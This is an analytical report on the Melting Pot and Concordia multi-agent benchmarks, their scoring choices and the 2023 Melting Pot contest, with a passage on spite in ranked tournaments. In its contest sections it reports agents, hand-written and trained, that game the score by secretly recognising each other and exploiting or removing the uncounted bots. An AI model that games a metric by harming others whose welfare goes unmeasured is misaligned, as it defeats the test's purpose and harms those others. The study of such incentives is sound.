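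Researchers also need realistic alternatives. Cebrian and colleagues built a simple simulation in which each new researcher either creates a benchmark or picks an existing one, usually a popular one. When almost nobody created benchmarks, a single benchmark came to dominate. When just one newcomer in 10,000 did, concentration fell sharply. Discouraging people from reusing old benchmarks made little difference. The simulation leaves out the resources needed to build a benchmark, which are the main obstacle in practice. But it suggests that the Cooperative AI Foundation may be protecting already popular benchmarks by requiring grant applicants to extend an existing one or justify a new one.

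A free licence solves only part of this. It lets people use, study, change and share software, but Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain that openness is harder to define for AI because the systems are more complex. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition covers a model's parameters and information about its data as well as the code. Concordia's code can be open while the language model inside an agent is not. Cebrian and colleagues note that even when everything is open, the institution in charge of a benchmark still coordinates which tasks to add, how to calculate scores and what counts as failure. A university group can legally copy Melting Pot and change the scoring, but it can't make reviewers and other groups adopt the new version.

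## What Melting Pot measures and what it leaves out

Melting Pot's games, bots or score could influence research if they favoured some kinds of agent for reasons users hadn't chosen. DeepMind described all three in enough detail for others to check. Developers could build their agents almost however they liked, but DeepMind decided who those agents would meet in the test and whose reward would count.

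| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Method for building agents, including hand-written rules | Developers |
| Rewards, partners and time in training | Developers |
| Which games to study | Developers, who can also add their own |
| Two-dimensional worlds that agents see as pixels | Melting Pot's makers |
| A test among strangers | Melting Pot's makers |
| How the strangers behave | Melting Pot's makers |
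| The main score | Melting Pot's makers |

### From training to test

Melting Pot compares methods of producing agents rather than individual agents. Leibo and colleagues use the term "multi-agent population learning algorithm" for any process that takes a substrate and produces a population of agents that can act in it together, each making its own decisions. A research group uses its algorithm to produce a population for each substrate, and the algorithm is judged by how well each population does in the tests.

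In version 2.0, Clean Up has seven players, and apples worth 1 point each replace the berries of the first release. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and players have to leave the apple orchard to clean it. They can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps, either to punish someone who never cleans or to get rid of a rival.

Each agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, most of them ahead of it, and has to learn the rules by trial and error. Such a game is called a partially observable general-sum Markov game. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the world, and "general-sum" means that one player's gain is not necessarily another's loss. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the players' actions.

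While training their agents, developers can change the rewards, or show the agents information about other players that won't be available in the test. Training stops before the test. The evaluation software then picks focal agents from the population at random and fills the remaining places with bots. Because it picks each agent independently, a developer can't arrange for one agent to clean while another eats. Leibo and colleagues chose this method to penalise populations of specialists, which can fail if the draw includes no cleaner. Agents can still divide the work, but they have to decide who does what during the test.

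The proportion of bots varies between scenarios. With m focal agents and n bots, a scenario is in resident mode if m > n and in visitor mode if n > m. (*Melting Pot Contest* gives the condition for visitor mode as n < m, a slip that repeats the condition for resident mode.) Resident mode usually tests whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join it. Visitor mode often tests whether agents can recognise the customs of a majority and adapt to them. Leibo and colleagues illustrated the need for both with a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

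Melting Pot tests agents with bots they haven't met in training, much as ImageNet tests image classifiers on photographs they haven't seen. In the 2021 experiments, some agents did well with their training partners but not much better than random with the bots, which is a good reason to test agents among strangers. However, agents can't learn from one test to the next, so the results provide little evidence about relationships that develop over many meetings, on which much human cooperation depends.

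The first release had a third mode, universalisation, which tested what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Every player was a copy of the same agent, and there were no bots. An agent that always left the cleaning to others would do badly, because none of its copies would clean either. Leibo and colleagues used this mode to find populations that depended on specialists. Google DeepMind's project page for the software no longer lists universalisation among the things that Melting Pot tests.

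Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for Clean Up, including these five:

| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What the designers thought would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Eat, and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them |
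| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 steps | Clean while the bots are eating |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two others are cleaning | Have at least two agents spend some time cleaning |
| 2 | 5 | Clean if at least three others are cleaning | Help to get the cleaning started, then eat |

The best response in two of these scenarios is to let the bots do the work. Agapiou and colleagues defended this for the scenario with altruistic bots. The bots will clean anyway and rarely eat, so a focal agent that joins them wastes time and leaves apples unpicked. This makes sense if the aim is to get the group as many apples as possible. A researcher who thinks cooperation means doing a fair share of the work would want the opposite result, but an agent built on that principle would lose points in this scenario.

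### How designers make the bots

Designers train a bot using the game's record of events, such as a player eating an apple or hitting someone with the beam, and can reward or penalise the bot for any of them. For example, the designers needed bots that never attack for Commons Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare, so they penalised the bots each time they used the beam. Learning is much harder for a focal agent, which has only pixels and its ordinary reward to learn from.

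The bots must also cope with agents their designers have never seen, so the designers train them alongside "free" bots, which receive the game's normal reward and are therefore likely to behave much like a developer's agents. The designers usually leave the free bots out of the final scenario. In the trial rounds, each new bot meets both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

Some behaviour is hard to produce with a single reward. One of Clean Up's bots, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning, so the right action changes during the game. The designers build such bots with what they call the "puppet" method. They first train a neural network to pursue several simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. Then they write a short program that chooses the goal based on what is happening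 in the game. For this bot, the program sets the goal to cleaning if at least two other players are cleaning, and to eating otherwise. The network has learned how to move around and use the tools, but a person has written the rule about when to cooperate.

Small changes to the rule make the bots behave differently. A "suspicious" bot waits to clean until three other players are cleaning. A "nice" one cleans for at least 200 steps before it starts copying what others do. Agapiou and colleagues took this sense of "nice" from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the 1980s.

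Trained bots let Leibo and colleagues build several tests from each game. But the bots can respond only to the kinds of behaviour their designers anticipated. Suppose an agent tries to encourage cleaning by leaving apples for anyone who has just cleaned. This might work well with people, but a bot that only counts cleaners would ignore it. The test therefore favours agents that recognise familiar strategies, such as returning favours, over agents that invent new ways to cooperate.

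The choice of bots also limits what anyone can learn from a score. The organisers of the 2023 contest labelled each of its 51 final scenarios with the abilities it required, using 16 labels. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the labels for choosing partners, excluding people and acting under time pressure applied to exactly the same scenarios. An agent that did well in those might have been good at choosing partners or just quick. The labels for teaching and for punishing others also always appeared together. The researchers, who included Melting Pot's lead author, Leibo, recommended clearer labels and more scenarios for each ability.

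### Whose reward counts

The main score is the focal per-capita return. If Rᵢ is the total reward that player i can expect in one episode, and players 1 to m are the focal agents, then

focal per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

Total welfare, as *Melting Pot Contest* defines it, adds up the rewards of all N players, including the bots:

total welfare = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

Since N = m + n, total welfare is also m times the focal agents' average plus n times the bots' average, and the score leaves out the second term. The score and total welfare would always rank populations the same way if there were no bots, but one of the Clean Up scenarios has two focal agents and five bots, so the score doesn't count what happens to five of the seven players.

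Suppose that four focal agents and three bots play Clean Up, with these invented rewards:

| Invented example | Each focal agent | Each bot | Focal per-capita return | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30 | 5 | 30 | 135 |
| Policy B | 24 | 20 | 24 | 156 |

Policy A might drive the bots away from the orchard with the beam, and policy B might spend more time cleaning and let the bots eat. Melting Pot ranks A above B, although the seven players together earn 21 fewer points under A.

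If the bots never clean, some people will feel that the bots deserve their 5 points. Total welfare has its own bias, because it counts an apple the same whether a cleaner or a freeloader eats it. The contest's organisers wrote that they used the total for simplicity and mentioned two alternatives. Nash welfare multiplies the players' rewards, so a very low reward for any player drags down the result. Rawlsian welfare is the reward of the worst-off player. Policy B also scores better on both alternatives, so the ranking in this example depends on whether the bots' rewards are counted, not on how the rewards are combined.

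The organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence required agents to promote social welfare. To account for welfare, they kept only scenarios in which an agent could reach its goals and promote welfare at the same time. They then measured cooperative intelligence as the average focal return across these scenarios. But an agent could score just as well by getting the same reward at the bots' expense, and some teams took advantage of this in 2023.

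Agapiou and colleagues said they chose the focal average because they wanted a score that was rigorous, easy to interpret and usable in every game. Some Melting Pot games are purely competitive, with one side's gains equal to the other's losses, so total welfare is always zero and can't separate good agents from bad ones. This is a good argument for using a single score across the whole suite, but it doesn't apply to the contest, whose organisers had excluded such games.

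The focal average does measure one kind of cooperation. An agent that cleans the river so that three other focal agents can eat raises the score, even if its own reward falls. The score also falls when agents let strangers exploit them. Leibo and colleagues tested both points by training "prosocial" versions of their agents, which shared rewards with their training partners. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. But across the suite, they scored lower than selfish agents, partly because they had met only cooperators in training and some bots exploited them.

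The same experiments showed that a higher score could go with worse results for strangers. Leibo and colleagues calculated the bots' average reward in mixed-motive and cooperative games, leaving out scenarios with a focal majority, and found that bots earned more when they met prosocial agents than when they met selfish ones. A developer who followed the main score would usually have chosen the selfish agents. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures, the bots' average reward and how evenly rewards were spread among them. They thought both could help predict how agents would affect people, but neither counted toward the ranking.

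The focal average also doesn't measure inequality among the focal agents. In one version of Commons Harvest, a player can guard a room of apples and keep the others out. Agapiou and colleagues noted that agents could take turns instead, which would produce just as many apples and share them more fairly. They had never seen agents learn this, and admitted that the score wouldn't reward it.

The common scale from 0 to 1 has a further problem. Agapiou and colleagues expected the worst agent in each scenario to be one that acted at random and the best to be an "exploiter", a self-interested agent trained directly on the test. But in Clean Up with three bots that never clean, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In Coins, a game in which players hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, but when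 the researchers watched the trained agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### Pixels, people and conversation

Melting Pot's games run on an engine that DeepMind developed from an internal research system. Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020) argued in *DeepMind Lab2D* that two-dimensional worlds are easier to design and understand than three-dimensional ones and lose little of what matters. They also need little enough computing power for smaller laboratories to use them. A simple two-player game ran at about 250,000 frames per second on one processor core, so simulating the world took negligible computing power compared with training the agents.

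Agents have to learn to interpret the picture before they can learn anything about the other players. Each square of the world is an image of 8 by 8 pixels, which the contest's organisers found slowed down training. When they shrank each square to a single pixel, the agents did about as well, so most of the visual detail made little difference to the result.

Besides language, Leibo and colleagues left out turn-based games and games with realistic physics. They thought others could add scenarios with language later. The 2023 contest didn't allow agents to send each other messages, though they could signal through visible actions. In Clean Up, an agent can therefore stop cleaning in protest, but it can't offer to clean in return for half the apples or explain why it has attacked someone. Most human bargains depend on such talk, so a researcher who wants to study it would need another tool,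 such as Concordia.

Melting Pot's official tests also leave out people. In the launch announcement, Leibo and colleagues named human users as an example of the unfamiliar individuals that agents would have to deal with, but agents in the tests meet only bots. The engine can mix human and computer players in one game, according to Beattie and colleagues, and Google DeepMind supplies scripts that let someone play Melting Pot's games with a keyboard. The tests probably use bots partly because they are always available and every research group can test against the same ones.

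*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studied people playing a five-player version of Clean Up and varied whether they were anonymous. People may clean more when others can identify them, but a bot that counts cleaners does not change its behavior to protect its reputation. A good score with Melting Pot's bots is therefore weak evidence that an agent would work well with people.

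### What developers can choose

Google DeepMind had little direct control over the methods developers used with Melting Pot. Developers can train agents separately or together, let them imitate others, or write all their behaviour by hand. The company's two example training programs both use reinforcement learning, but it tells users not to treat them as advice on how to get good scores. The winner of the 2023 contest used hand-written rules, even though the contest was meant to advance multi-agent reinforcement learning.

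Developers can also choose among many games. Google DeepMind says the suite now has more than 50 substrates and more than 256 scenarios, although the 2022 report describes 49 substrates. The scenario figure is out of date. *marl-jax*, a paper about training software, gave the same figure in March 2023, and the developers added the contest's scenarios in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a list of changes to the software. The organisers had made 51 new scenarios for the final evaluation, and the developers later deleted a duplicate, so the total is probably a little over 300.

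Most of these scenarios involve mixed motives, but the suite also has purely competitive games and games in which all players want the same thing. The games draw on ideas from economics, evolutionary biology, game theory and other fields. Google DeepMind also publishes instructions for adding substrates and scenarios, and users may train the bots for them in any way they like. The selection of games therefore doesn't by itself limit researchers to a narrow set of questions.

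This makes the overall ranking less meaningful. In 2021, V-MPO had the best average of the three algorithms that Leibo and colleagues tested, and A3C had the worst. In the 2022 results, an improved version of A3C came first. Agapiou and colleagues thought the improvement was the main reason, but they had also replaced the original games and bots, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable.

People can also keep a game and change what they measure. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses Clean Up to study how different degrees of altruism affect agents' rewards and fairness within the group. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests language models on new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, and reports how much the players earn and how evenly they share the rewards. Measuring both showed that the model that earned the most, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also had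 one of the most even distributions, though no model fully solved either dilemma.

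## What the 2023 Melting Pot contest rewarded

Unlike researchers who use Melting Pot for their own projects, entrants in the 2023 contest could not choose what to measure. For eleven weeks they worked on the same four games and competed for the same score, so their entries show what people build when someone else has fixed the measure. The organisers said in the conference listing for the *Melting Pot Contest* that they wanted to study how "current definitions of cooperative intelligence" affected the agents people designed.

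### Games, money and entries

The organisers looked for substrates that were varied, solvable and likely to need different kinds of cooperation. They settled on four:

| Game | Players | What the players do | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Pick apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river | 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then play them against someone they meet | 6 |
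| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls that pay rewards; they can also destroy walls and remove other players for good | 4 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries of three colours; the commoner a colour, the faster it ripens, but players prefer different colours | 3 |

Entrants could study the 22 public scenarios in detail, including the code of the bots. For the final ranking, the organisers made 51 hidden scenarios of the same general kind, with changes such as a different number of focal agents or a different mix of bots. The contest had three phases:

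| Phase | Scenarios | Games played per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During the ten-day practice phase, teams could test their agents on 12 hidden scenarios up to twice a day, see their scores, and make adjustments. The same 12 scenarios made up nearly a quarter of the final test, so teams had already had feedback on that part of it, although they never saw the hidden bots' code.

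AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let entrants design their agents however they liked, provided the agents didn't connect to anything outside the test. Entrants could therefore use hand-written rules, even though the contest was about learning. Winners had to release their code under an open licence to collect prize money.

The prizes were $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. The sponsors advertised up to $60,000 in computing credits and travel grants, but only $20,000 appears in the official rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation granted MIT $134,175, in the name of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the contest's organisers, to develop a benchmark of cooperative intelligence.

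The hidden scenarios later became part of Melting Pot, so the charity had helped pay to extend Google DeepMind's tool. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, one Clean Up scenario had used the wrong bot. One Territory scenario was a duplicate, so the final test had only 50 different scenarios.

The published entry figures differ because they count different things. *Melting Pot Contest* reports more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, while the foundation reports 672 submissions from 117 teams, about six per team. Only 73 teams appear in the development phase results, perhaps because the others sent agents that failed to run. By the practice phase, 23 teams were left, about a fifth of the 117.

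The contest was popular by number of participants. For comparison, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports just over 200 participants in another multi-agent contest at the same conference. But most of the evidence about what the score encouraged comes from the 23 finalists, mainly the top dozen, whose agents the organisers watched in action.

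### From rewards to a ranking

An apple in Clean Up and a wall in Territory are worth different amounts, so the organisers put each scenario on a common scale:

score = (entry's reward − worst baseline's reward) / (best baseline's reward − worst baseline's reward)

If the worst baseline earned 10 points per agent and the best earned 50, an entry that earned 40 would score 0.75, and one that earned 70 would score 1.5. AIcrowd then averaged the scores within each game and averaged the four game averages, so each game counted equally regardless of how many scenarios it had.

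The organisers describe the baselines in one passage as the best and worst results from the Melting Pot 2.0 paper, and in another as the random agent and the exploiters. Beating the exploiters would be more impressive, because they had already trained with the bots used in the test.

Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1 overall. The result does not seem to be luck, since the confidence intervals of the top teams barely overlapped and the order stayed the same when the organisers excluded the best and worst quarter of the games, though the teams were then much closer together. The organisers thought the strong results from learning agents showed "significant community-driven progress". That is fair if progress means higher scores, but the leading teams had tuned their agents to four specific games, while the published baselines came from general-purpose algorithms.

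The scale has no upper limit, so a very high score in one game can make up for poor scores elsewhere. An entry that scores 3.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in four games averages 1.1 and beats an entry that scores 1.0 in all of them, despite doing worse in three of the four. Similarly, the top two teams in the contest did extremely well in a few games and badly in the others.

The scale also depends on the gap between the baselines. If the worst and best baselines earned 10 and 12 points in a scenario, each additional point would raise an entry's score by 0.5. In the earlier example, with baselines at 10 and 50, each additional point would raise it by only 0.025.

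### How the leading teams treated strangers

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for its agents to follow in each game, rather than training them. The agents searched for the shortest path to a berry or an unclaimed wall and kept out of range of the bots' weapons. The organisers thought the method succeeded because the games were fairly easy to understand, so the team could watch its agents play, spot a weakness and fix it. They expected trained agents to do better in games with more complicated rules.

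*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of five leading teams. One other team, monkey_king, wrote rules for its agents, and three trained agents by reinforcement learning. The trained entries also relied heavily on their designers' knowledge of the games. Team Tess-v1 designed new rewards for each game, and in Clean Up it rewarded agents that had recently cleaned whenever any agent ate an apple. MeltingTeam gave each agent in Clean Up the group's average reward, which encouraged its agents to share the work.

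Three students at Xiamen University in China entered as team rookie. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) describes how they labelled images from 1,000 moments of play and trained a program to turn the pixels into a list of objects. They then trained their agents to maximise the team's total reward, using a method that estimates each agent's contribution to it. By their own account, they came second despite mixing up the codes for red and blue berries, which they noticed only on the last day.

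Whatever their method, many of the leading teams wanted their agents to tell focal agents from bots. The rewards in the prisoner's dilemma game show why. When a focal agent meets a cooperative bot, it earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Defection reduces the bot's reward from 3 to 0, but the bot's reward doesn't count toward the score. When two focal agents meet, both rewards count, so mutual cooperation earns 6 points and one-sided defection only 5. The best plan is therefore to cooperate with focal agents and exploit the bots, unless the bots retaliate. Some bots did retaliate. After one, two or three defections against them, depending on the bot, they defected for the rest of the game.

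MeltingTeam described this plan as ideal, but it couldn't work out how to recognise bots from the pixels, so it trained agents that always cooperated. Other teams found ways to recognise bots in other games. At the start of Territory, Marlshmallows' agents turned and fired their wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and assumed that any neighbour who didn't do the same was a bot. Later, two focal agents meeting for the first time fired the beam as a greeting. A focal agent has at most eight other players to greet, so the agents treated anyone who fired more than eight times as a bot. Team rookie's agents painted the middle of each of their four walls and used the pattern to recognise each other.

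In Clean Up, recognising each other mostly helped agents share the work. The agents of both rule-writing teams first lined up, then after 30 or 35 steps took jobs according to their place in the line. In one scenario, the bots would clean if a single focal agent started, so the focal agents lined up to find each other, got the bots cleaning and then left to eat. The organisers didn't think this was necessarily antisocial, and the Melting Pot 2.0 team had recommended much the same plan for a similar scenario.

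Territory, by contrast, could reward aggression. The organisers published images from one game in which two focal agents removed the only bot and then shared the territory. In some public scenarios the bots were aggressive, so removing one could be self-defence. In others the bot did nothing, but a focal agent could still gain by taking its walls. Tess-v1 gave its agents 1 point for removing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. Qin and colleagues thought that players in this game "should be extremely aggressive".

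The pattern went beyond a few striking games. The organisers compared the rewards of focal agents and bots for the top 12 teams and found that high-scoring teams often left the bots badly off. The problem was worst among hand-written entries. This is strong evidence that a high score didn't mean an agent cooperated well with strangers, the ability the contest was supposed to test.

### Ability profiles

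The organisers also tried to work out what each of eight entries was good at by fitting a statistical model that used their labels for the scenarios. The model predicted an entry's results with a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 for a guess based on the entry's average score. The winning entry was very good at visiting groups of strangers and at defending itself, but was among the worst at the prisoner's dilemma game. One low-ranked entry was the best of the eight at Allelopathic Harvest.

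Tešić and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with more entries and seven of the labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. Their model gives each entry a number between 0 and 1 for each ability, and a "base chance" for scenarios that don't require it. The model predicts an entry's result in a scenario by multiplying the seven numbers that apply, one for each ability.

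The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity of 0.42, so its predicted result was half as good when a scenario required it to return favours. One entry from a lower-placed team had 0.81 and 0.83, so the requirement made almost no difference to its predicted result. The top entries generally had the highest base chances, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues thought it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help.

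The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the bots' rewards. The base chances were fairly close, at 0.84 for the winning entry and about 0.77 for one of the lower-scoring ones. A high base chance may also just mean that an agent was good at finding apples and avoiding obstacles. Tešić and colleagues also dropped six labels because entries did no worse in scenarios that had them, and some of those labels may have described social abilities that the entrants' agents had.

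### What the organisers learned

The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but they hadn't allowed for hand-written agents, which exploited it. They wished they had ranked entries separately in each game, which would have stopped teams from winning by doing well in only a few. They also thought that using more than one measure of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour.

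Ranking entries by game would reduce the advantage of specialists. In the invented example above, the steady entry would beat its rival in three of the four games. But it wouldn't protect the bots, since a team could come first in all four games by exploiting them. Counting the bots' rewards in the score would address that. When a focal agent defects against a cooperative bot in the prisoner's dilemma game, its reward rises from 3 to 5, but the pair's total falls from 6 to 5.

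The organisers suggested that future contests measure how agents affect the bots, as a sign of how agents might affect people. They also suspected that the hidden scenarios had been too similar to the public ones, and wanted more varied tests.

Exploitation was less severe in trained entries than in hand-written ones, but their designers were responding to the same incentive, so the lesson about hand-written rules seems too favorable to trained agents. Tess-v1 and team rookie both used reinforcement learning. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for removing other players, and team rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with each other but "even strongly defect" against bots.

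In 2021, the contest's four Google DeepMind organisers had all helped to propose counting the bots' rewards. They could have reported the bots' average on the public leaderboard without changing any of the games. The omission looks more like an oversight than an attempt to steer the field, because the same people published the result, which reflected badly on the contest.

### Spite and indifference

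A different kind of contest can make entrants spiteful rather than just selfish. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University discusses tournaments in which every entry plays every other entry, as in Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In principle, organisers could pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, but then they would be paying people just for entering, and charging an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. They also can't control who gets the prestige, so in practice they reward a high ranking.

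Oesterheld argues that this encourages spite. Suppose an entrant has 100 points and a rival has 105, and the entrant can give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 10. An entrant who cares only about points would refuse, but one who cares about the ranking would accept, because they would then lead by 99 to 95.

His remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Entrants in group A play only against entrants in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Entrants then can't improve their rank by hurting an opponent, because they are never ranked against anyone they play.

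The split makes the results less informative. With 40 entrants, each would normally face 39 opponents, but two equal groups would leave only 20 (Oesterheld gives 19). If the organisers publish the entries, outsiders can also run the full tournament and announce a different winner, and entrants who expect this have a reason to be spiteful again. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but readers then couldn't tell a narrow win from a large one. The 2023 contest's rule that prizewinners must release their code would make the problem of outside reruns worse, although it also lets other researchers check and reuse the entries.

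Oesterheld doubts that spite matters much in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others without losing much yourself. He expects more of it in complex games and in contests with few entrants. Spite could matter even in a large contest if only two entries had a real chance of winning and they could recognise each other. The greetings that Marlshmallows' agents used in Territory suggest that recognition wouldn't be hard to arrange.

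His argument doesn't explain what went wrong in 2023. Entries in that contest played with the organisers' bots and never met each other, so they were already in the position that his split is meant to create. An entrant had no reason to give up 1 point to hurt a bot, because a bot couldn't overtake anyone in the ranking, but also had no reason to give up 1 point to save a bot from losing 100. The bots did badly because their results didn't count toward an entrant's score, and splitting the entrants into groups would not have changed that. A future contest between entries would need separate groups to remove the reward for spite, and would also need to measure other players' welfare so that entrants aren't rewarded for ignoring it.

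### Influence on the entrants

The contest supports the claim that a shared score affects how people design their agents. Several teams independently decided it was important to tell the two sides apart, a problem created by the way Melting Pot calculates its score. Drivers and negotiators rarely need to know which of the people around them will count towards the same average. Without that score, the teams would have had much less reason to work on secret greetings.

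The score also affected how entrants described their work. Qin and colleagues called their second place a "substantial contribution to the advancement of cooperative intelligence", and in the same paper explained how their agents would defect against bots and encroach on other players' territory. They had some grounds for the claim, since the organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the average reward of the focal agents. But a reader who saw only the ranking would be misled about how these agents treated others.

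It is harder to argue that Google DeepMind steered entrants towards its own aims. The organisers wanted trained agents that could cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations, but the winner was a set of hand-written rules that often did well while leaving the strangers worse off. That result did little to promote reinforcement learning, if the company had wanted to do so. Whoever designed the scoring influenced the entrants but could not predict what they would produce.

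The contest also can't show whether anyone changed their field of research. Entrants chose to compete for prizes for a few months. Some may already have been working on cooperation, and others may never have returned to it.

The partnership view better explains what happened afterwards. Tešić and colleagues, including two of the contest's organisers, used its detailed results to question its ranking. But the organisers might have avoided the problem if they had sought outside advice before choosing the score.

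The Cooperative AI Foundation had hoped the contest would lead to agreement on how to measure cooperation, but the organisers concluded that "reasonable-sounding metrics do not work well across the entire suite". They planned to apply these lessons to a successor contest, run by many of the same people, in which language-model agents would interact in Concordia.

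## How Concordia works and what its 2024 contest found

Concordia let the organisers test agents that could talk, which Melting Pot's agents couldn't. *The Concordia Contest*, the NeurIPS conference listing, gave the aim as agents that use language to cooperate despite "competing interests, differing values, and potential miscommunication". Entrants no longer had to interpret pixels or steer a character around a map.

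### One turn of haggling

In Haggling, one of the contest's five substrates, two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over the price of fruit for several rounds. In an invented example, Ada paid 2 coins for a box of apples that Ben can resell at home for 5. Any price between 2 and 5 makes both better off than no deal. At 3 coins Ada gains 1 and Ben gains 2, and at 4 coins Ada gains 2 and Ben gains 1.

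In the terms that Vezhnevets and colleagues use for version 2.0, Ada's turn goes like this:

1. The game master sends Ada an observation in English, for example that Ben has offered 2 coins. Ada's memory component stores the sentence.
2. The engine, the loop of code that runs the simulation, requests an action from Ada. The request can call for free speech, a choice from a list or a number.
3. Ada's context components prepare information, all at the same time. One might fetch memories of earlier deals with Ben. Another might ask the language model what kind of person Ada is and pass on the answer.
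4. A single acting component combines these texts into a prompt and asks the language model what Ada does next. The model might reply that Ada refuses to go below 4 coins.
5. The game master decides what happens as a result. If Ben has accepted the price, it can move 4 coins to Ada and the apples to Ben.
6. The game master tells both merchants what they saw or heard, and the next turn begins.

The contest ran on version 1.8.9, which had the same cycle but a slightly different structure. The contest's paper, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, represents an agent's policy as LLM(f(o)). Here o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffolding that turns observations into a prompt, and LLM is the language model that answers. An agent can call the model several times in one turn, so it can do a lot of its reasoning before it acts.

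The memory needs a second program, a text embedder, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the agent can find memories that resemble its present situation. Users supply both the embedder and the language model, according to the package's official page, Google DeepMind's *Concordia*.

The page's example agent works through three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do. The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who thought people generally act as if answering them. An agent like this behaves as a person with its history might, and has no reward to maximise. That suits a simulation of human society better than a contest that ranks agents by their returns.

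Designers can also choose how much of the world to leave to a language model. For instance, code can count coins while the game master's language model determines whether an insult ends the negotiation. In Melting Pot, code determines every outcome, so an apple is always worth the same. Concordia's game master can describe events that nobody programmed, but can also make mistakes. Two weeks before the contest opened, the developers were still adjusting a prompt to make the game master equivocate less, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025). In the contest, a language model also helped turn the events into scores.

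### Version 2.0 and the freedom it leaves users

In the 2023 design, Vezhnevets and colleagues treated the game master and the players as different kinds of program. In version 2.0, released on 4 July 2025, both are "entities", which are named containers for components. An entity can also represent a company or a court, with components for its accounts or its proceedings.

The new version also separated the order of play from the rest of the simulation. A sequential engine lets players act in turn, as in a conversation, and a simultaneous engine lets them act at the same time, as when traders submit bids. Simulations no longer need a clock, and users can save one partway through and resume it. Beginners can copy and change ready-made sets of components, called prefabs.

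Concordia's makers said in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* that users could now build complex scenarios without writing new code. Users no longer had to code the components themselves, but they still needed some programming to put them together, which made the United Nations University's web interface useful.

The 2025 technical report described a third way of playing, in which users act whenever they like, as on social media. Version 2.4.0 added an engine for it in March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026). Version 2.3.0, released the month before, let users give the agents and the game master different language models and removed all the code that the developers had marked as outdated.

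Concordia as a library leaves users more freedom than Melting Pot, but the 2024 contest took most of that freedom away:

| | Melting Pot's official test | Concordia as a library | 2024 Concordia contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Two-dimensional games | Anything a user can describe or program | Five situations chosen by the organisers |
| Agents | Any method that turns pixels into actions | Any components and any language model | Any scaffolding around one model |
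| Strangers | Ready-made bots | The user decides | The organisers' bots, then other finalists |
| Success | Average reward of the tested agents | No score required | Scores set by the organisers |

Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that the way a user assembles components influences "what kinds of questions the scenario is set up to explore". Users of the library make this choice themselves. A sociologist could use the library to study how gossip spreads, without adopting any of the contest's games or its idea of success. Google DeepMind would influence such a user mainly through the examples and ready-made parts, which are easier to copy than to replace.

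### Five situations and 14 hidden tests

The organisers chose situations in which they thought an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. Before the contest, they also listed the abilities that each one required:

| Substrate | What the players do | Abilities listed |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some pubs may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
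| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working while others strike | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
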